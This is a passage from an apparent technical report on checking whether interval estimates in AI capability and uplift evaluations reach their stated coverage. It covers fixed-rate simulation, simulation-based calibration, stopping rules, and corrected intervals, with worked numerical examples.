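of attempts. With 10,000 attempts, a typical interval runs from 4.3% to 5.2% and excludes the true rate. With 20 attempts, the interval is so wide that it usually contains both rates and the error goes unnoticed.

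This grader overstates true success rates below about 23%, because failures are common there and the grader passes some of them, and it understates rates above 23%. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* avoids the discrepancy by defining success relative to the grader, but a safety decision depends on whether the model really succeeded.

Pooling doesn't reduce this error if every task has the same grader, because the hierarchical model can't distinguish a lenient grader from a more capable AI model. False passes distort an uplift ratio most when they occur in the group with fewer real successes. If the true success rates are 10% with AI and 1% without, the true ratio is 10, but this grader's results would give about 3.

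## Checking coverage at fixed true rates

An interval's coverage depends on the evaluation's design, the analysis and the true success rates. An evaluator knows the design and the analysis and can compute coverage at many possible true rates, so they can find out at which rates the interval lacks its stated coverage before running any trials.

### The procedure

1. Choose a set of true rates p₁, …, pₘ and calculate the true value of the functional, g(p).
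2. Generate one set of results from these rates, following the evaluation's actual design.
3. Run the planned analysis on the results, with its real prior, to get an interval from L to U.
4. Record whether the interval contains g(p), lies wholly below it (U < g(p)) or lies wholly above it (L > g(p)).
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times with the same true rates, and calculate the share of each outcome.
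6. Repeat everything for other sets of true rates, and map the shares over the whole range.

The "actual design" includes everything that affects the results. If attempts run in batches with shared conditions, the simulated outcomes should be correlated in the same way. If an automated grader makes mistakes, the program should generate the real outcomes, apply the grader's errors, and compare the interval with the real success rate. If the evaluator would drop a faulty task after seeing its results, the program should drop tasks by the same rule.

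The true rates stay fixed across the repetitions in step 5. For a hierarchical model, this means each task keeps its own fixed rate. Drawing new rates from the prior each time would be simulation-based calibration, which a correct analysis would pass even if its coverage were poor at particular rates.

A case with a known answer helps catch programming errors. With ten stages, ten trials per stage, independent uniform priors and a true success rate of 99% at each stage, coverage should be zero, and every interval should lie below the true value.

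### Exact enumeration and simulation error

When the possible results are few, no simulation is necessary. The Active Site trial had 77 participants with AI and 76 without, so the numbers of successes on any one task can take 78 × 77 = 6,006 combinations. The interval for each combination doesn't depend on the true rates, so a program has to compute it only once. The coverage for the uplift ratio is then a weighted sum:

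C(p₁, p₀) = the sum of P(j | p₁) × P(k | p₀) over every j and k with L(j, k) ≤ p₁/p₀ ≤ U(j, k),

where j and k are the numbers of successes with and without AI. Trying another pair of true rates changes only the weights, so a map of thousands of pairs takes little time.

Symmetry can make larger problems feasible to compute. Ten stages with ten trials each have 11¹⁰ possible results, about 26 billion. But if all the stages have the same prior, the interval for the product doesn't depend on which stage had which count, so only 184,756 different intervals need to be computed.

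Otherwise the evaluator has to simulate. If the true coverage is c and the program runs R repetitions, the standard error of the estimated coverage is

√(c(1 − c)/R).

At 95% coverage, the standard error of the estimated coverage is 0.7 percentage points with 1,000 repetitions and 0.2 with 10,000. A thousand repetitions are therefore enough to tell 80% coverage from 95%, but not to reliably tell 94% from 95%.

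Estimating an interval from simulated posterior draws adds noise. With 4,000 independent draws, the estimated lower end of a 95% interval cuts off 2.5% of the posterior on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.25 percentage points. If the evaluator will publish an interval based on 4,000 draws, the check should use 4,000 too. The check can take a long time for hierarchical models. If each fit takes a minute, 10,000 repetitions at one set of rates take about a week on a single processor.

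### Which true rates to test

Coverage needs to be checked at other true rates as well as the observed ones. If some trials succeed with AI and none succeed without it, the ratio of the observed rates is infinite, so they give no finite true ratio to test the interval against. Twenty failures in twenty trials without AI are compatible with a true rate of 2% and with one of 0.1%, and the interval for the ratio can have very different coverage at those two rates.

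The evaluator should therefore test a region of plausible rates, including the nuisance parameters. For two groups, a simple region combines a 97.5% Clopper–Pearson interval for each rate, which gives a joint confidence of at least 0.975², or just over 95%. The main outcome of the Active Site trial had 4 successes with AI and 5 without, so the region runs from 1.2% to 14.0% with AI and from 1.8% to 16.0% without. Within it, the ratio of the rate with AI to the rate without ranges from about 0.07 to 7.7. If coverage is good throughout the region, the evaluator no longer has to trust the point estimate, though the true rates may still lie outside the region.

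Some of the test points should lie on the decision threshold, where an interval that misses the true value is most likely to change the decision. If the threshold is an uplift ratio of 2, the points should include rates of 4% and 2% as well as 40% and 20%, because coverage may be close to the stated level for one pair and far from it for the other.

Rates near 0 and 1 need a finer grid, so equal steps in log-odds are better than equal steps in the rate. Steps of one percentage point leave no points between 0 and 1%, where many of the coverage failures for rare successes occur. For a single rate, exact enumeration can find the minimum coverage without a grid. Between two neighbouring interval endpoints, the set of counts whose intervals contain the rate stays the same, and the probability of that set either rises, falls, or rises and then falls. Coverage is therefore lowest next to an endpoint.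 With 20 trials there are 42 endpoints, and checking just below and just above each one is enough. There is no equally simple shortcut for several rates.

### The average, the minimum and the direction

Average coverage over the map depends on how much weight each set of true rates gets. The average can be close to the stated level even when coverage is close to zero in the corner that matters, so the evaluator should also report the minimum coverage and the rates at which it occurs.

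The lowest coverage estimate in a simulated map is biased downwards, for the same reason that the best of several set-ups looks better than it is. If true coverage is exactly 95% at each of 100 points, and each estimate uses 1,000 repetitions, the lowest estimate will average about 93.3%. A new, longer simulation at the few points with the lowest estimates corrects this.

Intervals that fall entirely above the true value should be counted separately from those that fall entirely below it, because coverage can be close to 95% even when most misses are on one side, as in the circle example. For a dangerous capability, a method with 92% coverage whose misses all overstate the danger may be preferable to one with 95% coverage whose misses all understate it.

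### Efron's accuracy formula

A full map of coverage takes a lot of computing when each posterior is slow to fit. Efron (2015), in *Frequentist accuracy of Bayesian estimates*, derives a check that takes much less, using only the posterior draws the analyst already has. The check treats a posterior mean as a function of the data and estimates how much that mean would vary across repeated experiments. Efron (2012), in *Bayesian inference and the parametric bootstrap*, had already separated this "external" variation from the "internal" error that comes from using a limited number of simulations.

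For independent success rates, the formula becomes

variance of the posterior mean of g ≈ the sum over tasks of nᵢ p̂ᵢ(1 − p̂ᵢ) × cᵢ²,

where p̂ᵢ is the observed share of successes in the nᵢ trials of task i, and cᵢ is the posterior covariance between g(p) and the log-odds of pᵢ. The covariance measures how far the posterior mean would move if task i had one more success. The other factor is the estimated sampling variance of the number of successes.

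For 3 successes in 20 trials with a uniform prior, the posterior covariance between p and its log-odds is 1/22. The standard deviation of the posterior mean over repeated evaluations is then √2.55/22, or 7.3 percentage points. The posterior's own standard deviation is 8.0 points, so the two standard deviations are similar in this case.

The method also works for posterior probabilities and interval endpoints. In one of Efron's examples, a model of diabetes data gives a 76% posterior probability that a patient's disease progression is below a certain value. The frequentist standard deviation of that probability is 30 percentage points. An evaluator who plans to declare an AI model safe when a posterior probability passes 95% would do well to calculate that probability's frequentist standard deviation.

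Another example uses a ratio of success rates, which is similar to an uplift ratio. Researchers exposed colonies of human muscle cells to mouse nuclei and counted how many thrived. With a Jeffreys prior, the 90% credible interval for the ratio of the day-five success rate to the day-one rate runs from 2.92 to 3.80. The endpoints have standard deviations of 0.22 and 0.31 and a correlation of 0.999, so if the researchers repeated the experiment, the whole interval would move up or down with little change in length.

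These figures measure how much the interval moves from sample to sample, but coverage also depends on bias. In Stein's problem with 100 means, the posterior is about 200 too high and coverage is practically zero. Efron's formula gives a standard deviation of about 28 in a typical sample, slightly less than the posterior's 32, so comparing the two would suggest that the interval is, if anything, cautious. Efron also suggests checking for bias by comparing the posterior mean with the maximum-likelihood estimate. In Stein's problem this check would find only half of the error, because the maximum-likelihood estimate is itself about 100 too high.

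The formula is also least reliable when successes are rare. If a task has no successes, p̂ᵢ is zero and its term vanishes, so the formula assigns the task no sampling variation, just as the textbook interval does. Efron expects the formula to work reasonably well for Poisson counts with a mean above about 10, and many dangerous-capability evaluations have fewer successes than that. The formula is best used as a quick warning that a posterior estimate is unstable, and a good result from it does not replace the full procedure.

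### Mapping coverage by regression

With many unknown rates, even a coarse grid is too large. Five tasks with ten possible rates each give 100,000 combinations, and 1,000 repetitions of each would require 100 million simulated evaluations. Dalmasso, Masserano and colleagues (2021), in *Likelihood-Free Frequentist Inference*, avoid the grid. Their field is scientific simulators, such as models of particle detectors, where researchers can generate data but can't write down the likelihood. The diagnostic itself works for any interval:

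1. Draw a set of true parameters at random from a distribution that covers the whole region of interest.
2. Simulate one data set from them and compute the interval.
3. Record a 1 if the interval contains the true value and a 0 if it doesn't.
4. After many such draws, fit a model that predicts the ones and zeros from the true parameters.

The fitted probability at any point estimates coverage there. Each estimate uses simulations with similar parameters, so no point needs a thousand repetitions of its own. Dalmasso and colleagues point out that standard goodness-of-fit checks test only coverage averaged over the parameter space, whereas this method can show where intervals cover too much or too little. *Amortized Simulation-Based Frequentist Inference for Tractable and Intractable Likelihoods* (2023) describes training a neural network for the same purpose, and *Trustworthy scientific inference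 with generative models* (2025) includes a nearly identical algorithm.

Evaluators can extend the idea by recording whether each interval contains the true value, is too low, or is too high, and fitting a model for all three outcomes. They also need to choose the distribution in step 1 carefully. If it is uniform between 0 and 1 for each rate, only 1% of the simulations will have a rate below 1% on any given task.

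The regression assumes that coverage changes smoothly with the true rate, but coverage for counts jumps, so a smooth curve overstates coverage on one side of a jump and understates it on the other. With several tasks, there are more possible results and the jumps are usually smaller, which makes regression more reliable in the cases where it is also more useful. Even then, a curve that isn't flexible enough can miss a narrow dip in coverage. It is safest to use the regression to find suspicious regions and then run the fixed-rate procedure inside them.

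### A published check at twenty values

Checks at fixed values are uncommon in AI evaluation. One comes from Hofer, Maynez and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference*, who combine a small number of human ratings with a much larger number from an automated rater. Their functional is the share of a system's answers that humans would accept:

P(accept) = P(accept | rater passes) × P(rater passes) + P(accept | rater fails) × P(rater fails).

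The quantity depends on three unknown rates, each given a Jeffreys prior. In an initial test, the researchers drew 1,000 sets of plausible true rates, simulated one data set from each, and found that 48 of the 95% intervals missed the true value. This result is an average over sets of true rates and gives little information about coverage at any single set. They therefore picked 20 of the sets for which the interval had missed and simulated 1,000 new data sets from each. The intervals missed in 4.49% of the 20,000 simulations, and between 37 and 54 times for each set of rates. A similar experiment for side-by-side comparisons of two systems found a miss rate of 3.9%.

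The total has a standard error of 0.15 percentage points, so coverage at these values is slightly above 95% on average. If all 20 values had the same coverage, the number of misses per value would typically range from about 33 to 57 by chance. The observed range is narrower, so there is no sign that coverage differs between the values.

Choosing values that the interval had already missed makes the test more demanding. If 20 values chosen at random all had good coverage, that result would still be compatible with bad coverage at up to 14% of values, by the same calculation that gives the Clopper–Pearson bound after 20 failures. But if the interval always missed at 1% of values, those values would account for about ten of the 48 original misses, and a random 20 of the 48 would almost certainly include at least one. A fault at one value in 10,000 would probably not have appeared among the first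 1,000.

The larger limitation is that Hofer and colleagues drew the true rates from posteriors fitted to ten question-answering systems, for which humans accepted between 59% and 73% of the answers. With 100 to 500 human ratings in each simulated data set, most of these cases are far from the boundaries at 0% and 100%. The check is good evidence for systems like those ten, but it provides no evidence for a capability that succeeds in 1% of attempts, because no set of true rates in the test resembles that case.

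### The stopping rule is part of the design

Evaluators may stop when the answer looks clear, or add trials when it doesn't, instead of fixing the number in advance. The stopping rule doesn't affect the posterior. After 1 success in 8 trials, the uniform prior gives Beta(2, 8) whether the evaluator planned eight trials or stopped on seeing that result. But coverage depends on how often each result occurs, and the stopping rule changes that.

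Suppose the true success rate is 50%, which is also the decision threshold. The evaluator uses a uniform prior and stops as soon as the 95% interval lies wholly on one side of 50%, or after 20 trials. Five failures in a row are enough to stop, as are seven failures and one success. Counting every possible sequence gives exact coverage:

| When the evaluator looks at the interval | Coverage at a true rate of 50% |
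|---|---|
| Only after 20 trials | 95.9% |
| After 10 and 20 trials | 94.6% |
| After every trial | 82.5% |

Checking the results after every trial raises the share of intervals that miss the true rate from 4% to 17.5%, although each interval is the correct posterior interval for its data. With no limit on the number of trials, every evaluation would eventually stop with an interval that excludes the true rate. Coverage averaged over the uniform prior is still exactly 95% in all three rows, so a simulation that draws true rates from the prior can't detect the problem.

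A stopping rule based on the width of the interval is less harmful because it doesn't depend on reaching a particular conclusion. *Don't Pass@k* recommends that evaluators add samples until their credible intervals are as narrow as they specified in advance, and that they declare a difference between models only when the intervals don't overlap. Its simulations with known success rates measure how quickly the ranking of the models becomes correct. For example, two simulated models with average success rates of 60.8% and 62.1% need about 199 trials per question before they appear in the right order 95% of the time. That result is about ranking with a number of trials fixed in advance, so it doesn't show how often an interval contains the true value when evaluators stop at a chosen width.

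Width can still depend on luck, because an interval for a single rate is narrower when the observed rate is close to 0 or 1. Suppose an evaluator with a uniform prior stops once the 95% interval is at most 30 percentage points wide. With no successes this happens after 10 trials, with one success after 15, with two after 18 and with three after 21. If the true rate is 35%, all four intervals lie below it, and 4.7% of evaluations end with one of them. With a fixed 21 trials, the interval would be too low 3.3% of the time. An unlucky run of failures narrows the interval, so the evaluator stops before later trials can correct the low estimate. The effect fades when the target width requires hundreds of trials, since the stopping point is then almost predictable. It is largest in small evaluations where successes are rare, and the error there is toward understating the danger.

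*CELEUS* (June 2026) measures coverage at the moment of stopping. It studies methods that select questions one at a time from a large pool and stop when a 95% confidence interval for the model's error is five percentage points wide. In a synthetic test with 50 runs of 1,000 simulated evaluations each, an earlier method called Cer-Eval missed the true value 16.1% of the time, more than three times the nominal 5%. The new method missed it 2.1% of the time. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of stopping, because Cer-Eval also uses the same results to sort questions into groups and to compute its interval. Hofer and colleagues also saw coverage fall, to between 86% and 92%, without any early stopping, when their method used the human ratings both to group answers and to choose the number of groups.

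*CELEUS* protects its coverage with e-processes, which resemble a gambler's winnings from betting against a candidate value. The winnings start at 1, and if the candidate is the true value, their expected amount is at most 1 whenever the betting stops. The chance that they ever reach 20 is then at most 5%. An interval made of all the candidates whose winnings have stayed below 20 therefore has at least 95% coverage under every stopping rule, even if nobody wrote the rule down. It has to be wider than an interval for a fixed number of trials.

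Without that protection, the evaluator has to write down the stopping rule in advance, and in step 2 the program has to generate trials one at a time until the rule ends the simulated evaluation. The evaluator also has to write down and simulate informal habits, such as running ten more attempts whenever a model comes close to succeeding, because nobody can calculate the coverage without an explicit rule.

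## Checking calibration on average and against real evaluation data

Simulation at fixed rates measures coverage directly, but published tests of Bayesian intervals usually take the easier approach of reporting average coverage, either over true rates drawn from a prior or over small samples from a large set of real results. These tests catch faulty code and badly chosen formulas, but a method can pass them even if its intervals never contain the true value for the strongest models or the rarest successes.

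### Simulation-based calibration

Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018), in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, describe a test for any program that produces posterior draws. For an uplift ratio with 20 trials per group and uniform priors, it works like this:

1. Draw true success rates from the prior, say 31% with AI and 7% without, and compute the true ratio, 4.4.
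2. Simulate the trials at those rates. Suppose there are 7 successes with AI and 2 without.
3. Run the analysis on these counts, take 99 posterior draws, and compute the ratio for each.
4. Count how many of the 99 ratios lie below 4.4. This number, between 0 and 99, is the rank of the true value.
5. Repeat with new true rates each time, perhaps 1,000 times, and test whether all 100 ranks are about equally common.

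A correct program passes because drawing rates from the prior and then counts from those rates produces each combination of rates and counts as often as drawing the counts first and then the rates from their posterior. Given the counts, the true ratio is one more draw from the posterior, so it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the order. Talts and colleagues prove this for any single number computed from the unknowns.

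A histogram of the ranks shows what kind of fault a program has. Peaks at both ends mean the posterior is too narrow, and a hump in the middle means it is too wide. An excess of high ranks means the posterior draws are too low, so intervals tend to lie below the true value. Many algorithms produce successive draws that resemble one another, which also causes peaks at the ends. The evaluator therefore has to thin the draws before computing the ranks.

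Small faults are hard to see in a histogram of ranks. Talts and colleagues suggest grouping the ranks so that each bar holds about 20 simulations on average. With 1,000 simulations and 50 bars, even a correct program will usually produce bars of about 10 to 32 simulations. In their example of HIV prevalence in Kenya, the histogram looked fine, and only a plot of the cumulative share of ranks showed a slight excess of low ranks. They attribute the excess to an approximate algorithm that performs poorly when counts are close to zero. They consider the algorithm good enough for Kenya, where national prevalence was about 5.4%, but not for a country with a prevalence of 0.1%.

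### What the ranks detect

The test compares code that simulates data with code that analyses them, and it fails if the two disagree. In one of Talts and colleagues' examples, the simulated coefficients have a standard deviation of 10 but the analysis assumes 1, so the histogram has clear peaks at both ends.

Evaluators should compute ranks for the quantity they plan to publish as well as for the individual rates. Suppose a hierarchical model estimates two stages together, so that their posterior draws are positively correlated, and a bug shuffles one stage's draws before the program multiplies them. The ranks for each stage remain uniform, but the interval for the product is too narrow, so the product's ranks are not uniform. *Prior-Posterior Derived-Predictive Consistency Checks for Post-Estimation Calculated Quantities of Interest (QOI-Check)* (2024) extends this kind of check to quantities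 calculated after the model has been fitted.

A program that ignores the data and returns draws from the prior also passes the basic test, because the true value and the draws come from the same distribution. Modrák, Moon and colleagues (2022), in *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation*, solve this by also ranking quantities that depend on the data. They particularly recommend the likelihood, the probability of the simulated data at a given set of rates. The true rates usually fit the data better than unrelated draws from the prior, so a program that ignores the data produces too many high ranks. They also break ties at random, which matters if the prior gives positive probability to a success rate of exactly zero.

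The improved test can in principle detect any mismatch between the simulator and the analysis, given suitable quantities. But Modrák and colleagues point out that it can't detect a difference between the statistical model and the process that produced the real data. If the simulator and the analysis both assume independent trials and a perfect grader, the ranks will be uniform no matter how badly those assumptions fail in the actual evaluation.

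### A correct posterior with zero coverage

The interval for the end-to-end success rate of ten chained stages passes simulation-based calibration, because with ten trials per stage, independent uniform priors and correctly computed posteriors, the ranks of that rate are exactly uniform. But the interval never extends above 65%, so it always misses the true end-to-end rate of a model that passes each stage 99% of the time, which is 90%.

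The test doesn't detect this because it almost never simulates such a model. Under these priors, the probability of an end-to-end rate above 65% is about 5 in 100 billion. In 10,000 simulations, the strongest model will typically complete the chain about 12% of the time. More posterior draws or a better test quantity wouldn't help, since the posterior is correct for the assumed prior.

Grouping the simulations by their counts wouldn't help either, because a correct posterior has uniform ranks in every such group. Grouping them by their true rates would help, and with narrow enough groups this check becomes the fixed-rate check.

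### Conditioning on the observed results

*Posterior SBC* (Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes a version of simulation-based calibration (SBC) for use after the real data have arrived, with the posterior in place of the prior. After 3 successes in 20 trials with a uniform prior, the evaluator draws a rate from the Beta(4, 18) posterior and simulates 20 new trials at that rate. If 5 of them succeed, the program analyses all 40 trials together, which should give Beta(9, 33), and the evaluator ranks the drawn rate among draws from this second posterior. Over many repetitions, the ranks should again be uniform.

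The original test can miss an algorithm that fails only in a small region of the prior, or that overestimates in one region and underestimates in another. In a hierarchical example with 50 groups of five observations, Säilynoja and colleagues found that the original test missed a computational error even with many simulations, while their version detected it. *Simulations in Statistical Workflows* (2025) describes a check tied to the observed data as often more relevant than one covering the whole prior.

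This version is useful for hierarchical models, whose algorithms are most likely to fail in this way. It doesn't help with the ten-stage interval, because after a perfect record the posterior probability that end-to-end success is at least 90% is about 3 in 10 million. The new simulations therefore again include almost no models as strong as the real one.

Researchers also test expected coverage more simply, by counting how often an interval contains the simulated true value, without calculating ranks. In *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026) distinguish this coverage, which is averaged over the prior, from coverage at a fixed parameter. They add that a method can have correct coverage at one nominal level but not another, and that its estimates can be biased even when its coverage is correct. They also describe the closure tests of particle physics, which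 amount to fixed-rate checks at a single point because researchers generate many synthetic data sets from one known reference model and repeat the full analysis on each.

### Coverage tests for language-model evaluations

Bowyer and colleagues use expected coverage to compare methods for small language-model evaluations. For each kind of quantity, they draw 100 sets of true values. From each set, they simulate 200 data sets at each of four sample sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), which gives 80,000 data sets in total. They compute intervals for each data set at 100 nominal levels between 80% and 99.5%. They repeat everything with five random seeds, and the standard errors of the coverage figures are about 0.1 percentage points or less.

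- **Single success rates.** With 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals based on the central limit theorem contain the true rate 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals also fall short. The Wilson interval and the uniform-prior credible interval stay close to nominal at every sample size.
- **Clustered questions.** When several questions share a passage of text, the textbook interval has low coverage in small samples even with a standard correction for clustering. The Bayesian model for clusters does well, as it does at fixed overall rates.
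- **Odds ratios.** Bayesian intervals again track the nominal level. A frequentist interval derived from Fisher's exact test guarantees coverage but is often too wide to be useful. It is infinitely wide for 43.5% of data sets with three questions per model, 17% with ten and 1.9% with 100.
- **F1 scores.** F1 measures how well a classifier finds positive cases without raising false alarms. Bayesian intervals are close to nominal, while bootstrap intervals have low coverage.

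The comparison favors the Bayesian intervals. The true values are drawn from the prior used in the analysis, so the averaging identity guarantees that the Bayesian intervals have their stated coverage on average, but it doesn't guarantee this for the other methods.

Coverage also varies widely around these averages, depending on the true success rate. With 100 questions and a true success rate of 1%, the textbook interval's coverage is 63%, compared with its average of 92.5%.

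### Mismatched priors and fixed rates

In an appendix, Bowyer and colleagues keep the uniform prior for the analysis but draw the true rates from Beta(10, 10), Beta(100, 20) or Beta(20, 100), which centre on 50%, 83% and 17%. The identity no longer applies, so good calibration is not guaranteed. The Bayesian intervals are somewhat too wide in small samples, but the excess shrinks quickly as the sample grows. However, the uniform-prior interval tends to have above-nominal coverage at moderate rates like these. Even Beta(20, 100), which is meant to represent a weak model, almost never produces a success rate below 5%.

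They also simulate 3,000 data sets at each of three fixed rates (50%, 80% and 95%) and report similar behaviour. For a fixed rate, coverage can be calculated exactly, and the next table does so for the 95% uniform-prior interval at their four sample sizes. Rates of 5% and 95% have the same coverage by symmetry.

| True success rate | 3 trials | 10 trials | 30 trials | 100 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
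| 50% | 100% | 97.9% | 95.7% | 94.3% |
| 5% or 95% | 85.7% | 91.4% | 93.9% | 96.6% |
| 1% | 97.0% | 90.4% | 96.4% | 92.1% |
| 0.2% | 0% | 0% | 94.2% | 81.9% |

The appendix doesn't test the rates in the last two rows, which are the most relevant to rare dangerous successes.

For comparisons of two models, the lowest fixed rate is 42%, and the largest true odds ratio is about 2.8, below Zhang's estimate of 4.16 for AI uplift on biology questions. None of the fixed pairs resembles an uplift study in which novices almost never succeed without AI. In that setting, the uniform-prior interval had only 36% coverage when the true ratio was 200.

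Bowyer and colleagues report no mismatched or fixed-rate test for F1, but its coverage is easy to work out. F1 equals 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN), where TP, FP and FN are the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives. Let q be the share of true positives among all items except the true negatives. Then

F1 = 2q/(1 + q),

which increases with q. Under their uniform prior on the four outcomes, the posterior for q is Beta(1 + TP, 2 + FP + FN), so the F1 interval has the same coverage as an interval for this one rate.

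Suppose a developer tests a monitor for harmful requests on 100 items, of which 95% are true negatives on average, and the monitor's true F1 is 98%. The 95% interval then contains the true F1 in only about 44% of tests. In the rest, the whole interval lies below the true F1 and so understates how well the monitor works. The main simulations would hardly ever include such a test set, because the prior gives a probability of one in 8,000 to so many true negatives.

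### The evalstats simulations

Arawjo instead tests the methods behind evalstats, an open-source Python package released with *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*. For pass-or-fail results, the simulations use 12 fixed success rates from 2% to 98%, samples of up to 100 items, and 2,000 data sets for each combination. Because the true rates aren't drawn from the analysis prior, Bayesian methods are not guaranteed to perform well. The simulations also give the lowest coverage across all combinations of rate and sample size.

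| Method | Average coverage, simulated | Lowest coverage, simulated | Average coverage, real data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | 82.6% | 16.6% | 90.6% |
| Wilson | 95.3% | 90.8% | 95.8% |
| Jeffreys | 95.6% | 89.0% | 95.6% |
| Uniform prior | 94.9% | 81.0% | 95.9% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 97.6% | 95.0% | 97.5% |

The Wilson, Jeffreys and uniform-prior intervals look equally good on average coverage, but their minimum coverage differs. The uniform prior's minimum of 81.0% is consistent with the exact coverage of 81.7% for ten trials at a true rate of 2%. These minimums are taken over 12 chosen rates, and coverage can be worse below 2%.

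Arawjo also ranks methods by an interval score, which adds the interval's width to 40 times the distance by which it misses the true value. The Jeffreys interval scores best, but Arawjo makes the Wilson interval the default to keep the package frequentist. The score is useful because it penalizes large misses more than small ones, whereas coverage counts them equally. But it penalizes misses too little when successes are rare. If ten trials all fail and the true rate is 0.1%, the uniform-prior interval runs from 0.23% to 28.5%. Its width adds 0.283 to the score and the miss adds only 0.05, although the lower end is more than twice the true rate. This miss matters if the evaluator then calculates the chance of at least one success over thousands of uses.

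When two models are tested on the same questions, the Bayesian method proposed by Bowyer and colleagues has average coverage of 97.4% and minimum coverage of 89.0%. Arawjo reports that the method deteriorates beyond about 125 questions. A likely reason is that it approximates the posterior by reweighting 10,000 draws from the prior, and few of those draws fit a large data set well. Simulation-based calibration is good at detecting this kind of computational error.

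### Treating a large run as the truth

The last column of the table comes from subsampling real results. Arawjo uses 15 pairings of a model with a benchmark from a public collection called OpenEval, and separate runs of six models on a set of nine benchmarks. The test has four steps:

1. Calculate the model's average on the whole benchmark and treat it as the true value.
2. Draw a small random sample of the items.
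3. Compute the interval from the sample and check whether it contains the full average.
4. Repeat many times and report the share of hits.

Arawjo acknowledges that benchmark results can be imperfect predictors of underlying performance, but says the test resembles the real task of using a small evaluation to approximate a large one.

For a single pass rate, testing intervals on samples drawn from real evaluation data can't reveal a failure of the binomial model, because the random sampling makes the model true. If 37% of the items are passes and the sampler draws them at random with replacement, the number of passes in the sample is binomial with a rate of 37%, whatever the items are. The result is then the same as a fixed-rate simulation at 37%, so the real data contribute only a realistic choice of rates. The test is more informative for continuous scores and paired comparisons, where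 the distribution of the real data affects the result.

Sampling without replacement makes intervals' coverage look higher than it is. If a sample of 100 items comes from a benchmark of 500, a nominal 95% interval covers the benchmark average about 97% of the time. This may explain why Arawjo's preferred interval for continuous scores has coverage of 95.1% in simulations of 100 items but 97.0% on real data.

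An evaluator could apply the same method to 1,000 attempts at one dangerous task, but when successes are rare, 1,000 attempts are too few to estimate the true rate reliably. If the true rate is 0.1%, there is a 37% chance that all 1,000 attempts fail. The evaluator would then take the true rate to be zero, and every sample drawn from the run would contain only failures. An equal-tailed interval with a uniform prior would have 0% coverage and a one-sided upper bound would have 100%, but neither figure measures coverage at a true rate of 0.1%.

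Even with a dozen successes in the large run, the measured coverage can depend on luck. Suppose the evaluator draws samples of 20 attempts from that run with replacement and uses a uniform prior. The measured coverage is 80% if the run had 11 successes and 98% if it had 12, because coverage jumps at a true rate between 1.1% and 1.2%. The evaluator can't tell from the large run which side of the jump the real rate is on.

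Some quantities computed from a success rate magnify the uncertainty in the large run. One success in 1,000 attempts gives an estimated 63% chance of at least one success in 1,000 further uses, but the Clopper–Pearson interval for the rate, converted to this scale, runs from 2.5% to 99.6%. The 63% estimate is therefore too uncertain to serve as the true value when testing a credible interval. An uplift ratio has the same problem if the large run without AI contains only one or two successes, and the ratio of observed rates is infinite if it contains none.

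A large run's estimate of the highest success rate among several set-ups is biased upward as well as noisy. If ten set-ups all have a true success rate of 20%, the highest observed rate after 1,000 attempts at each averages about 21.9%. Credible intervals for the maximum are also usually too high, so comparing them with this inflated rate understates their error.

If attempts ran in batches with shared conditions, the evaluator should also sample whole batches, because drawing single attempts from many batches removes most of the correlation that makes the published interval too narrow. An error by the automated grader affects both the large run and the samples, so the test can't detect it unless people check the large run's outcomes. For a chain of stages, the large run should consist of complete attempts. If the evaluator instead multiplies the stage rates from the large run and treats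 the product as the true success rate, the test will miss any route to success that bypasses a stage. Højmark and colleagues found this problem by running whole tasks.

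## Intervals corrected to reach their stated coverage

If a check shows that an interval misses the true value too often, the evaluator can change the prior, widen the interval or construct it differently. Only test inversion guarantees at least 95% coverage at every set of success rates. For a chain of stages with a perfect record, this guarantee requires almost no extra width. The other remedies give approximate coverage, coverage averaged over tasks, or a guarantee that depends on the evaluator's beliefs.

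### A prior on the quantity of interest

In the earlier example of ten stages with ten trials each and a true success rate of 99% per stage, independent uniform priors give zero coverage. If the evaluator instead uses the stage priors that make the prior on the end-to-end rate uniform, the interval is 71% to 99.8% after no failures and about 60% to 98% after one. The interval contains the true end-to-end rate of 90.4% if there are at most two failures in the 100 trials, and lies wholly below it if there are more. The chance of at most two failures is 92%, so coverage is also 92%. If the true rate is 80% per stage, coverage with these priors is close to 95%.

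The new interval is also narrower than the old one (28 percentage points after a perfect record, compared with 43). But the prior suits only this product. After ten successes in ten trials of one stage, it gives an interval for that stage from 91.5% to almost 100%. If the stage's true success rate is 90%, 35% of evaluations will have no failures and report this interval, which lies above the true rate. Matching priors have the same limitation, and they rely on large-sample approximations that fail near 0 and 1.

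A prior can also give the stated coverage at one sample size but not at others. In *Constructing and extending n=1 Bayesian confidence intervals for location parameters*, Gerard (2026) derives a prior for the mean of a normal distribution with unknown variance. With a single observation, the 95% credible interval misses the true mean at most 5% of the time, to within one in a million. With two or more observations, intervals from the same prior no longer maintain 95% coverage.

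*No prior over nuisance parameters is required for credible intervals* (Ritmeester, 2026) avoids stage priors by reducing the data to a statistic whose distribution depends only on the quantity of interest, so that only this quantity needs a prior. For ten stages, the evaluator could combine the first trial of every stage into one artificial run, the second trials into another, and so on. The number of runs in which all ten stages succeed is binomial, with the end-to-end rate as its success probability. With a uniform prior on that rate, coverage is the same as for any single rate. But this method discards a lot of information about weaker models. If every stage succeeds half the time, only one artificial run in 1,024 succeeds on average, so ten such runs provide almost no information about the end-to-end rate.

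### Adjusting the level by simulation

Another approach is to keep the posterior but change how much of it the interval includes. With two equally good set-ups and many trials, the 95% credible interval for the higher success rate has 88% coverage. The evaluator could find by simulation that a 98.3% credible interval has 95% coverage, and publish it as a 95% confidence interval.

Syring and Martin (2015), in *Calibrating general posterior credible regions*, adjust the posterior's spread instead of the level. They raise the likelihood to a power ω before combining it with the prior, and a power below 1 makes the posterior wider. To choose ω, they

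1. resample the original data with replacement many times,
2. compute a credible interval from each resample,
3. count how many of these intervals contain the estimate from the original data, which stands in for the true value, and
4. lower ω if the share is below 95%, raise it if the share is above 95%, and repeat.

If an analyst assumes a standard deviation of 1 and the true value is 3, the right power for the likelihood is 1/9, which makes the interval three times as wide. Calibration can also make intervals narrower. In a simulated regression with 100 observations, Syring and Martin's intervals for the slope had 95% coverage, while four alternatives had 98% coverage and were 11% to 23% wider.

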